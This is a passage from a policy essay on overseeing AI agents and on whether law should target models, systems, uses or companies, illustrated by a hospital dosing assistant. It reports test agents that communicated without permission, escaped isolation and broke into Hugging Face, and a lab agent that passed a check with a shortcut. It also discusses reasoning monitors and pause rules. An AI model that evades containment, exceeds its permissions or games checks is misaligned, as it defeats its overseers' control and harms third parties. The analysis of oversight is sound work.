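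The doctor on the ward can reject any draft but may largely lack the other three conditions. For example, the doctor cannot change which pages the assistant reads.

### Checking agents in a fruit fly laboratory

Passi and Singh did fieldwork with a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary scientific tasks. The laboratory's experts had trouble with all three forms of oversight that Passi and Singh describe: auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring the agent live, and steering it beforehand with instructions and limits.

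One task used videos of fruit flies near a small light that turned on and off. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved in each condition by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the test's tolerance and the agent passed. A less typical fly would have given a wrong result. The team discovered the shortcut only when it audited how the agent had reached the answer.

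Audits like this are slow. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five agents worked together on a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that would take about half an hour to read.

A person monitoring an agent live has even less time, so it helps to know what to look for. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. The lead researcher used a simple graph as a first check. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so one line on the graph should rise as the other falls. But the graph can look right even when every label is attached to the wrong frame. This happens when an agent confuses programming languages that number the first video frame 0 with those that number it 1. The team did not watch its agents continuously, so the example is better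 evidence of which cues help than of whether anyone could keep up with a working agent.

Steering involves a different tradeoff. The team argued over how much of the scientific method to put in an agent's instructions. Short instructions left the agent to make its own assumptions, while detailed ones could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions but cost more to run. Outside a laboratory, a user who has to spell out every step gains little by delegating the work.

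These are stories from one laboratory, so they can't show how often reviewers miss errors. But the reviewers were specialists whose job was to find faults in agents, and a doctor on a night shift has far less time to look.

### Approval fatigue

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. (Passi worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.) One problem is approval fatigue, in which people who answer a long series of requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

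Approving drafts unread is tempting on the ward because dangerous ones are rare. If 1% of drafts contain a dangerous dose, a doctor who reviews 40 drafts in a shift has about a 67% chance of seeing no dangerous draft (0.99⁴⁰). A doctor who approved everything unread would be right 99% of the time and would rarely get feedback suggesting that this was a bad idea. A more accurate assistant would make the problem worse, because reviewers would find even fewer errors. Reid and colleagues warn that review can become reflexive long before a particular failure gets through.

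The best evidence comes from older hospital software. A 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians who received automatic reminders about patients' care. For each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. The number of patients they saw made no clear difference, which suggests that the number of reminders and their repetition matter more than a heavy workload.

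This evidence is indirect. The study used existing records and was not an experiment. Its clinicians also dismissed warnings, whereas a tired reviewer of an AI agent approves requests. For evidence about agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on software developers' own accounts of how monotonous reviewing is.

### Loss of skill

CISA worries that plant staff will forget how to work by hand. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised the same concern in 1983. She called it an irony of automation, because operators have to take over when the automation fails, which is when the work is hardest.

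Doctors may lose skills in the same way. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so the AI may not explain the whole drop.

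A randomised experiment on learning gives stronger causal evidence. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students maths practice with or without a GPT-4 chatbot. Students with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice, but scored 17% lower in an exam without it than students who had practised without a chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. The students were learning a skill for the first time, so the result applies better to a junior doctor than to a consultant with 20 years' experience.

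Mitchell and colleagues also cite brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. These recordings fall far short of showing that those people became worse at judging an AI agent's work.

One objection is that people will adapt, just as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt, and the best design may change as people adapt.

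Several of their remedies would suit the ward. Doctors could choose a drug before seeing the assistant's draft, so that the draft doesn't influence their choice. They could take regular breaks from reviewing, and work some shifts without the assistant to maintain their skills. The hospital could also stop rewarding doctors for the number of drafts they clear. All of these take some of the time the assistant was meant to save, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

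### The warnings at OpenAI

Even an alert reviewer needs someone to act on what they find. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability communicated without permission, escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

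| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents using the internet when they were not allowed to | The significance of this did not reach the leaders of the July response |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
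| July 5 | Responders investigated a crashed software service and found that agents had taken control of it | They took it offline, removed the agents' access and blocked the weakness they had found |
| July 7 | The main repairs were in place | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations |
| July 11 to 13 | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the break-in at Hugging Face | The evaluations continued |
| July 19 and 20 | A new alert led staff to evidence that linked OpenAI's agents to the break-in | They stopped the evaluations and told Hugging Face |

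The leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered, although other staff had seen it twice. The leaders treated the crash as a security problem in one service and fixed that service. The agents began exchanging messages again the day after the evaluations resumed.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, emphasises that OpenAI did not learn of its own role until a week after the break-in.

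Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, attributes much of this to each group seeing only part of what happened. A researcher who reads an agent's transcript sees a model behaving oddly, a security team sees suspicious use of passwords, and the engineers who run a shared service see a crash. Each group has its own usual response, and none of those responses includes asking whether the whole evaluation should continue.

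Missing information may not have been the only problem. The *New York Times* reported in September that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. According to the newspaper's account, quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees were anonymous, and their emails were about monitoring in general, not this evaluation. But if the report is right, a warning reached people who could have acted on it, and they put the schedule first.

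According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing.

### Normalisation of deviance

Singh compares OpenAI's decisions to continue with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a seal in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights. Each time, they and their managers judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again and returned safely.

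The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. An organisation finds something that departs from its design or standards, examines it, and decides that it is acceptable. That decision becomes a precedent, so the next, slightly worse case looks normal too. Nobody has to break a rule or hide anything. The danger may look obvious to an outsider who sees the whole history at once, but the people involved saw one small step at a time.

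Staff on the ward could easily get used to a fault and stop reporting it. The first time the assistant uses an old body weight to work out a dose, the doctor reports it. By the fiftieth time, staff expect the error and correct the dose themselves. Each correction that prevents harm makes the fault seem more manageable, but a new doctor who hasn't heard about it may not catch the wrong dose.

The comparison fits OpenAI only in part. The June 27 decision may be an example of normalisation, since staff saw agents behaving in a way nobody had intended and let the evaluation continue. But normalisation requires people to know about the earlier problems and get used to them, and the July responders did not know about them. Vaughan's book also describes how a large organisation's structure can keep information from the people who need it, which she called structural secrecy. That seems to describe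 July 5 better. The two problems need different remedies. Sharing every report more widely would have helped the July responders, but unless someone had also set a point at which the tests had to stop, it might only have made staff more used to the problem.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, August 2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings, and promises clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It does not name the people or roles that will hold these powers.

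OpenAI's most specific change is a time limit for checking the most severe alerts. Automated monitors now read the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training and evaluations that use tools. The most severe alerts go to on-call staff at any hour. OpenAI expects those staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once, and to end a run when nobody responds.

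The 30-minute rule is an improvement because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. On June 27, the alert was real and the responders correctly identified its source, so under the new rule they should have paused the evaluation. But the rule would have applied only if the alert had been classed as one of the most severe, and somebody has to decide which alerts qualify.

### What outsiders could examine

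OpenAI invited METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the investigators had substantial access but worked under tight limits. OpenAI shared about 1,300 transcripts, and its staff answered questions openly. The investigators took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models.

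However, they had only six days on site and could not run the main model involved. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the sightings in May. The agreed questions also left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR writes that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

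METR also acknowledges a conflict that better access would not solve. Its investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. But they investigated the agents' behaviour, so the public account of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided still comes mostly from OpenAI.

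According to Common Dreams, the commentators Arnold and Llerena want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony after serious AI incidents. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the fatal Tesla crash in Florida. Such a body could investigate without being invited. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months.

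### Would better monitoring have been enough?

OpenAI offers evidence for a simpler explanation. The company already had software that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these evaluations. When OpenAI later tested its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

This argument is serious because people can't read the output of hundreds of agents as it appears, and a monitor that describes what the agents are trying to do is much more useful than an alert about unusual network traffic. Such a monitor could also have given the different teams the same account of events. In a test laboratory, software could even stop the work without waiting for a person, since a false alarm would waste only time and computing power. OpenAI says it eventually aims to make shutdown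 fully automatic for severe problems.

But the test was retrospective, and OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do worse on the next one. Staff also had earlier warnings than this monitor would have given. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the break-in, and the internal team's sighting more than six weeks before. An extra alert a day ahead would have helped only if the person who received it had been willing and able to stop the tests.

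Even with automatic shutdown, someone must have the authority to decide what triggers it and when work can resume. OpenAI's staff stopped the damaged service on July 5, but the break-in followed a decision to resume.

### Authority to stop and restart

In The Regulatory Review's *Responsible AI is a Management Problem, Not a Purchase*, Joshua Kroll compares monitoring tools to smoke detectors. A detector protects people only if the building also has an evacuation plan and a fire service that will come. Kroll argues that an organisation can buy monitoring tools but has to build the capacity to respond itself, with staff, training and a continuing budget.

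The doctor who approves drafts is only one part of that response. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish between overseeing single outputs, overseeing the whole system over time, and enforcing rules and contracts. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, a system designer watches for declining accuracy and retrains the model, and a compliance officer can insist on retraining. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent, a position some researchers call a "moral crumple zone".

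Passi and Singh advise organisations to specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its passwords or require it to repeat a task. On the ward, the medicines safety manager can suspend the ordering tool, but may be asleep when a problem occurs at night. The hospital could also let the senior doctor or pharmacist on each shift suspend it, and promise not to punish anyone for a false alarm made in good faith. This will cause some unnecessary stops, so the hospital must have its manual fallback ready first.

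Restarting the tool should be harder than stopping it. Singh wants OpenAI's safety team to review findings from both researchers and security staff before work resumes, and to be able to demand changes beyond the broken service. For instance, if the assistant has been using outdated patient weights, the integrator might repair the retrieval step and ask the hospital to switch the tool back on. The safety manager should refuse until someone has checked whether the same fault could affect allergy records or kidney test results. Whoever decides should not be under pressure to meet a release date or clear a queue of drafts.

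**Recording reasons.** OpenAI's report gives the on-call staff's advice on June 27 but not their reasons. If they had written a short note, for example that the activity was confined to the test environment and posed no outside risk, the July responders could have checked whether that was still true. Such notes also make normalisation easier to spot, because a reviewer can see when staff have repeatedly accepted the same fault for the same reason. The hospital should record decisions to continue as well as to stop.

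A front-line worker needs a way to reach the board when a manager ignores a warning. OpenAI has a safety committee at board level, but the two employees in the *New York Times* report took their concerns to executives who were also responsible for releasing the models on time. A ward pharmacist should be able to contact the hospital board's safety committee without going through the person who bought the AI assistant. The committee should also see every request to stop the assistant that a manager has refused, since it is least likely to hear about those cases otherwise.

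Boards also need to check that an old approval still applies. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, points out that a system can keep its approval and its paperwork while its role changes. A tool introduced to support decisions may end up making them, because people stop questioning its advice. Erpenbach recommends that boards treat major model updates, changes of supplier and new connections to other software as possible reasons to reopen an approval. At each review, they should ask what the system is doing now and who relies on it. The hospital's board might learn that doctors now approve most drafts within seconds, or that they have started using the assistant to write discharge letters, a use that nobody approved.

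## Should law cover the model, the system, the use or the company?

A hospital can decide who may suspend its AI assistant, but it needs a contract or a law to make the integrator announce a change of model or the developer report a security failure. A law could cover the AI model, the deployed system, how people use it, or the company that develops it.

Legislators have to decide what brings a company or person under the law, which lawyers call the trigger, and what the law requires of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the trigger and the requirements need not concern the same thing. For example, a law could apply to any company that has trained a very large model, and require the company to vet its staff for saboteurs.

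### Models and compute thresholds

Models are fairly convenient to regulate because few companies can build the most capable ones, and a regulator can examine a model before anyone puts it into a product. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that some extreme risks come "irreducibly" from the model. The witness compared regulating every application of a system like ChatGPT to a losing game of whac-a-mole.

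Laws and bills that target models usually apply above a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train the model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. No research shows that models become dangerous at either threshold. Both are rough ways to identify the largest models.

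Such proxies become less accurate over time in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models exceed the threshold. Some very capable models also stay below it because their abilities come from something the proxy doesn't measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that reasoned at length before answering. It beat many much larger models at maths and programming, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

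Counting the operations is also difficult. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's initial training, 1 × 10²⁵ for later training, and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data with another model. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is enough for the law to cover the model, but it falls to 9 × 10²⁵, which is too few, if the law doesn't count the operations used to generate the data.

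Legislators could instead name the dangerous abilities, but a developer might avoid looking for them, since finding one would bring the model under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe risks that no single model's score would reveal. A company might have a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has some. Either might be fairly safe alone, but not if the agent can query the weaker model.

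### Systems and uses

Rules for systems address harm most directly, because they can cover the retrieval step that fetches a patient's outdated weight as well as the model that calculates the dose. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that certifying an agent before release would mean anticipating every tool and setting it might encounter, including tools that do not exist yet. It proposes evaluating agents continuously in real use, much as society regulates driving or medical practice. But a system keeps changing and has no natural boundary, so lawmakers have to specify which changes create a new system and who is responsible for it.

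Rules for uses are more proportionate because the same model can suggest recipes and antibiotics, and only the second use needs a pharmacist's attention. *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, published in *IEEE Spectrum* in February 2026, argues for this approach. Supporters of the approach also say it leaves developers free to experiment.

Rules on use often come late, however, because legislators have to foresee a use or wait until it causes trouble. These rules also divide responsibility among regulators, with one for medicines, another for banks and perhaps none for an AI office assistant. And a hospital can do little about a model that learned during training to deceive people.

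Ball and Ramakrishnan add that rules on use can be more burdensome than rules on models. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs or services. They argue that a small business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. This is a good criticism of the bill's definition of a decision, but a narrower definition would avoid much of the problem.

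### Companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that safety is often a property of the systems and processes around a model, and conclude that the law should cover the large companies that control them. For example, it could apply to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on developing broadly capable AI. They compare AI with banking, where a failure inside the firm can make a previously safe product dangerous overnight.

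Company rules can cover conduct that product rules miss. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and a law that covered only products in customers' hands would not have applied. A company rule could also require reports at regular intervals and whenever a major decision might add serious risk, so regulators would not have to decide whether an update counts as a new model.

A company might split itself up to stay below the spending limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to deal with such tricks, and that there would be few companies to watch. They admit that they lack a "very good answer" for regulating the risks of dangerous abilities spreading to smaller developers.

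Their proposal would also not cover the hospital, and probably not its integrator, since neither spends $1 billion on AI development. This gap follows from their focus on the most advanced AI, and they accept that some rules on use may be needed too. But it means a company law cannot replace oversight of the ward.

### How the EU divides the duties

The EU's AI Act covers several of these targets. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the law's main division is between AI systems, which it regulates by their risks, and general-purpose models, which it regulates by their capabilities.

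Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A model can come under these extra duties by crossing the compute threshold or by a decision of the European Commission, which can consider factors such as autonomy and access to tools.

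A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet the model duties, and parts of it concern the company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer that follows the code must decide who owns each risk, who oversees it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. It must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. This would address some of the confusion over authority at OpenAI, if the people named have the power to stop a test.

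The system rules apply mostly to "high-risk" products. The company that puts such a product on the market, which the Act calls the provider, must manage its risks, keep technical records, design it so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after release. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the product and keep its logs.

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended use, so these rules cover the use as well as the system. AI counts as high-risk if its use is on the Act's list, such as sorting job applications. It also counts if it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of one. The hospital's antibiotic assistant would probably be high-risk by the second route, because EU law generally treats software that recommends treatment as a medical device.

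General-purpose products are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a product as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements showed a recruiter using the product to rank candidates. The guidelines are not binding. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the Commission expects to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

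One recent rule covers the model, the system and the use together. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if it designs a system for this purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, those safeguards could include training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs or restricting its use. A deployer breaks the rule only by using the system to make such images. The law therefore specifies what providers must prevent but lets them decide where to put the technical safeguards.

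### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The same amendments delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for regulated products.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first bans, for example on social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
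| December 2, 2026 | The ban on systems that make sexual images of children or intimate images without consent |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Unfinished technical standards were one reason for the delay. The Commission asked for them in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems.

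The model rules are already in use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. But the high-risk rules will not cover the antibiotic assistant until August 2028, and perhaps not even then. A high-risk product on the market before its deadline is exempt, as are further copies of it, until its design changes significantly. Products intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

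The exemption saves companies from reassessing every old product, but it gives an integrator a reason to sell the assistant before the deadline and then leave it unchanged. If replacing the model counts as a significant design change, the integrator would lose its exemption by switching to a safer one. Before the FDA introduced change plans, manufacturers of AI medical devices in the US had a similar reason not to update their software.

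### Agents under the AI Act

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, so the rules for models and for systems both apply. It describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary". The 2026 amendments mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of technologies that helps define which products an outside assessor is qualified to check.

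According to the law firm Freshfields, agents that work together would be assessed as a whole under the draft guidelines if they share a purpose or their joint outputs materially influence a decision about someone. A provider could not avoid the high-risk rules by giving each agent a small part of the job. There is a narrow exception for separable parts that do purely procedural or preparatory work.

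This should help with the hospital's two agents, one of which drafts orders while the other approves them. It helps less when the assistant sends a prescription to a pharmacy chain's agent. The assistant and the pharmacy's agent come from different providers and serve different organisations, and it is unclear whether they have a combined purpose or who would assess them together.

The rules for models also cover some of these interactions. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren identifies collusion and poor coordination as tendencies that developers must evaluate. A developer can test whether copies of its model collude, but it cannot find out that the hospital's allergy note never reaches the pharmacy.

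Agents that change with use are another problem. The Act requires a fresh assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, but not for changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that this distinction is unclear for agents whose behaviour drifts, and that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace the drift. It advises providers to first list all of the agent's external actions, the data it exchanges and the systems it connects to. If the antibiotic assistant starts storing notes about each consultant's preferred doses, a record of every note would at least show what had changed and when.

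### Where does the model end?

The EU's division works only if people can tell a model from a system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents for definitions of the two terms. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or related terms, but only 43 of a model. Many of the 43 defined a model only by its relation to a system. Most definitions in laws and standards came from work by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and kept the ambiguities in that work.

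Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its architecture (its mathematical structure) and its trained parameters (the numbers set by training). They define a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under this definition, the hospital's retrieval step and dose limit clearly belong to the system.

A small add-on called an adapter is harder to classify. Suppose the integrator wants the assistant to follow the hospital's antibiotic guideline more closely. It could put the guideline in the standing instructions, which would change only the scaffold. Or it could train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that adjusts the model's own. In one common method, W is a large table of the model's numbers, and A and B are two much smaller tables:

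adjusted table = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A typical A and B might together hold 65,536, about 0.4% as many. The integrator can keep A and B in a separate file and load them alongside the model, or add them to W permanently and save the result. The assistant gives the same answers either way, apart from tiny rounding differences, but the separate file looks like an extra component in the system and the merged version looks like a new model.

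Sun and colleagues' definition suggests that an adapter is part of the model, since it consists of trained parameters, but the integrator can remove it as easily as a page of instructions. In practice, the Commission's 2025 guidance on general-purpose models avoids much of this dispute. It treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The integrator's adapter would use far less, so the integrator would not count as the provider of a new model. But compute is a poor guide to a modification's effect, because a small adapter can weaken a model's trained refusals.

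The boundary between model and system has already mattered in legal disputes. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because parts of their system had led the model to produce the material. In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model, then let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. The disclosures changed the service, but the model may still have contained the data.

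Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, argued in its defence that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of faces. The company had to stop operating in the EU, Canada and Australia but stayed in business across most of the US. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that differences in privacy law mainly explain these results, so a better definition of "model" would probably not have changed them.

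### Three US state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses both a model trigger and a company trigger. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places its heaviest duties on those developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The operation count includes later training as well as the initial run, which answers one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's questions about compute, but the definition does not mention the compute used to generate artificial data.

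A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its model weights and governs itself. It must also assess catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models and send summaries of those assessments to the state. All developers of frontier models must publish a report when they release a new model. The law also protects staff who report certain serious dangers.

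New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large frontier developers, again those with revenue above $500 million, to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. California allows 15 days for an incident report, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent risk.

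Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Publishing a framework does not prove that staff follow it. An auditor could check whether they do, but the check depends heavily on what the auditor is allowed to see, as OpenAI's limits on METR's investigation illustrate.

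All three laws concentrate on the developer and cover very little of a deployed system. Under California's law, a risk is catastrophic only if an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law also makes some smaller harms reportable, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. A double dose based on an old body weight would not normally be reportable, even if it killed the patient, because nobody lost control of the model.

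The break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case. No injury has been reported, so it would probably have to qualify under California's rule on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That rule requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour. Lawyers could argue about whether a test of hacking ability was designed to produce an escape.

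### Gaps and duplicated duties

Applying the laws to particular failures makes the gaps easier to see.

| Failure | EU AI Act | The three state laws |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant uses an old weight and a patient gets a double dose | High-risk rules would cover it from August 2028, unless the product is exempt | Almost certainly outside them |
| A developer's agents break into another company during a test | Duties on systemic risk may apply | Possibly reportable |
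| The hospital's and pharmacy's agents together choose a drug the patient is allergic to | Each agent may have duties, but responsibility for the combination is unclear | Almost certainly outside them |
| A small developer releases a dangerous model trained with little compute | The Commission may be able to designate it as a systemic risk | Outside them if it stays below the compute threshold |

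Combining model rules with company rules, as the states do, lets regulators see a few developers closely but shows them almost nothing of the products built on those developers' models. It also duplicates work. After one serious incident, a developer might have to send separate reports to California and New York, with different deadlines, and a third to the EU. The cost is modest for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and the states could reduce the duplication by accepting a common form.

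The rules for models and systems overlap most when the same company makes both. The EU has partly solved this by putting many such products under its AI Office, which also supervises the models. Medical devices are an exception, so even if the model's developer also built the antibiotic assistant, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the assistant.

System rules can also repeat older laws for particular uses. A medical device in the EU already needs an assessment under medical device law, so the AI Act adds its requirements to that assessment instead of creating a second one. The 2026 amendments go further for machinery by moving most of the AI requirements into machinery law. They also require the Commission to identify, by August 2027, where other product laws already give equal protection and the AI Act's duties can be limited. This will save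 paperwork, but each exemption needs care because a device rule might require an accurate dose calculation without requiring that a tired doctor be able to check it.

Company rules and use rules overlap least, because they mostly cover different organisations. A state can require the developer to guard its model weights while a health regulator checks how the hospital treats patients. Together, these rules would suit the ward fairly well if they also covered the integrator, which is too small for the company rules and does not treat patients. In the US, the assistant might also be exempt from FDA review. An injured patient could still try to sue the integrator, but none of the three state laws would have required it to check the date of the body weight.

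## Who is accountable when no single part failed?

An injured patient who sues will want to know who was at fault, but the systems view seems to give every defendant an excuse. If safety depends on the whole system, each company can say that the system failed even though its own part worked.

### An overdose with every part within its specification

Suppose a patient comes to the ward at night with a severe infection. The patient weighs 50 kg, but the latest weight in the record is 75 kg, measured 11 months ago. The integrator's retrieval step accepts any weight less than a year old, so it sends 75 kg to the model. The drug requires 5 mg per kilogram, and the model correctly calculates 375 mg from the weight it received, but the patient needs 250 mg. The pharmacy database blocks only doses above 500 mg. A tired doctor, reviewing the 38th of the 40 drafts the rota allows, sees a dose that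 looks ordinary, with no weight beside it, and approves the draft. The drug permanently damages the patient's kidneys.

Every part met its specification, as on the Mars Polar Lander, but people wrote those specifications. Someone at the integrator decided that an 11-month-old weight was recent enough, and someone at the hospital that one doctor could check 40 drafts in a shift. Software can meet its requirements even when the person who set them was careless, so someone may have done something wrong even though no part failed. Deciding what each party owes the patient is still hard.

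| Party | What it could have known | What it could have done | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Some products would give its model old data, though not that this one did | Train the model to ask how old a weight is | Very large |
| Integrator | The one-year rule and the date of each weight | Shorten the limit or show the date on the screen | Small, unless insured |
| Database supplier | One fixed limit cannot suit every patient | Offer limits based on weight | Moderate |
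| Hospital | The rota and how often staff weigh patients | Weigh patients on arrival and shorten the queue | Large, usually through insurance or the state |
| Doctor | The patient looked much lighter than 75 kg, but not which weight the assistant had used | Ask for a new weight | Small, though the employer usually pays |

The integrator was probably best placed to prevent the overdose, but it may be unable to pay for a lifetime of kidney treatment. The developer could easily pay but had little reason to know about the one-year rule. Making the richest company pay would do little to get anyone to check the date, but if only the most careless company has to pay, the patient could get nothing.

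### The problem of many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this difficulty as the problem of "many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). The phrase comes from political theory, where it referred to decisions involving so many officials that it is hard to tell who is responsible. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Software faults, the machine's design, and the manufacturer's testing and response to early complaints all contributed.

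Nissenbaum listed three other barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies own their programs while disclaiming liability for them. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit all four barriers for machine learning. Bugs are now an even easier excuse, since a developer can describe a harmful output as one of the errors any statistical model makes.

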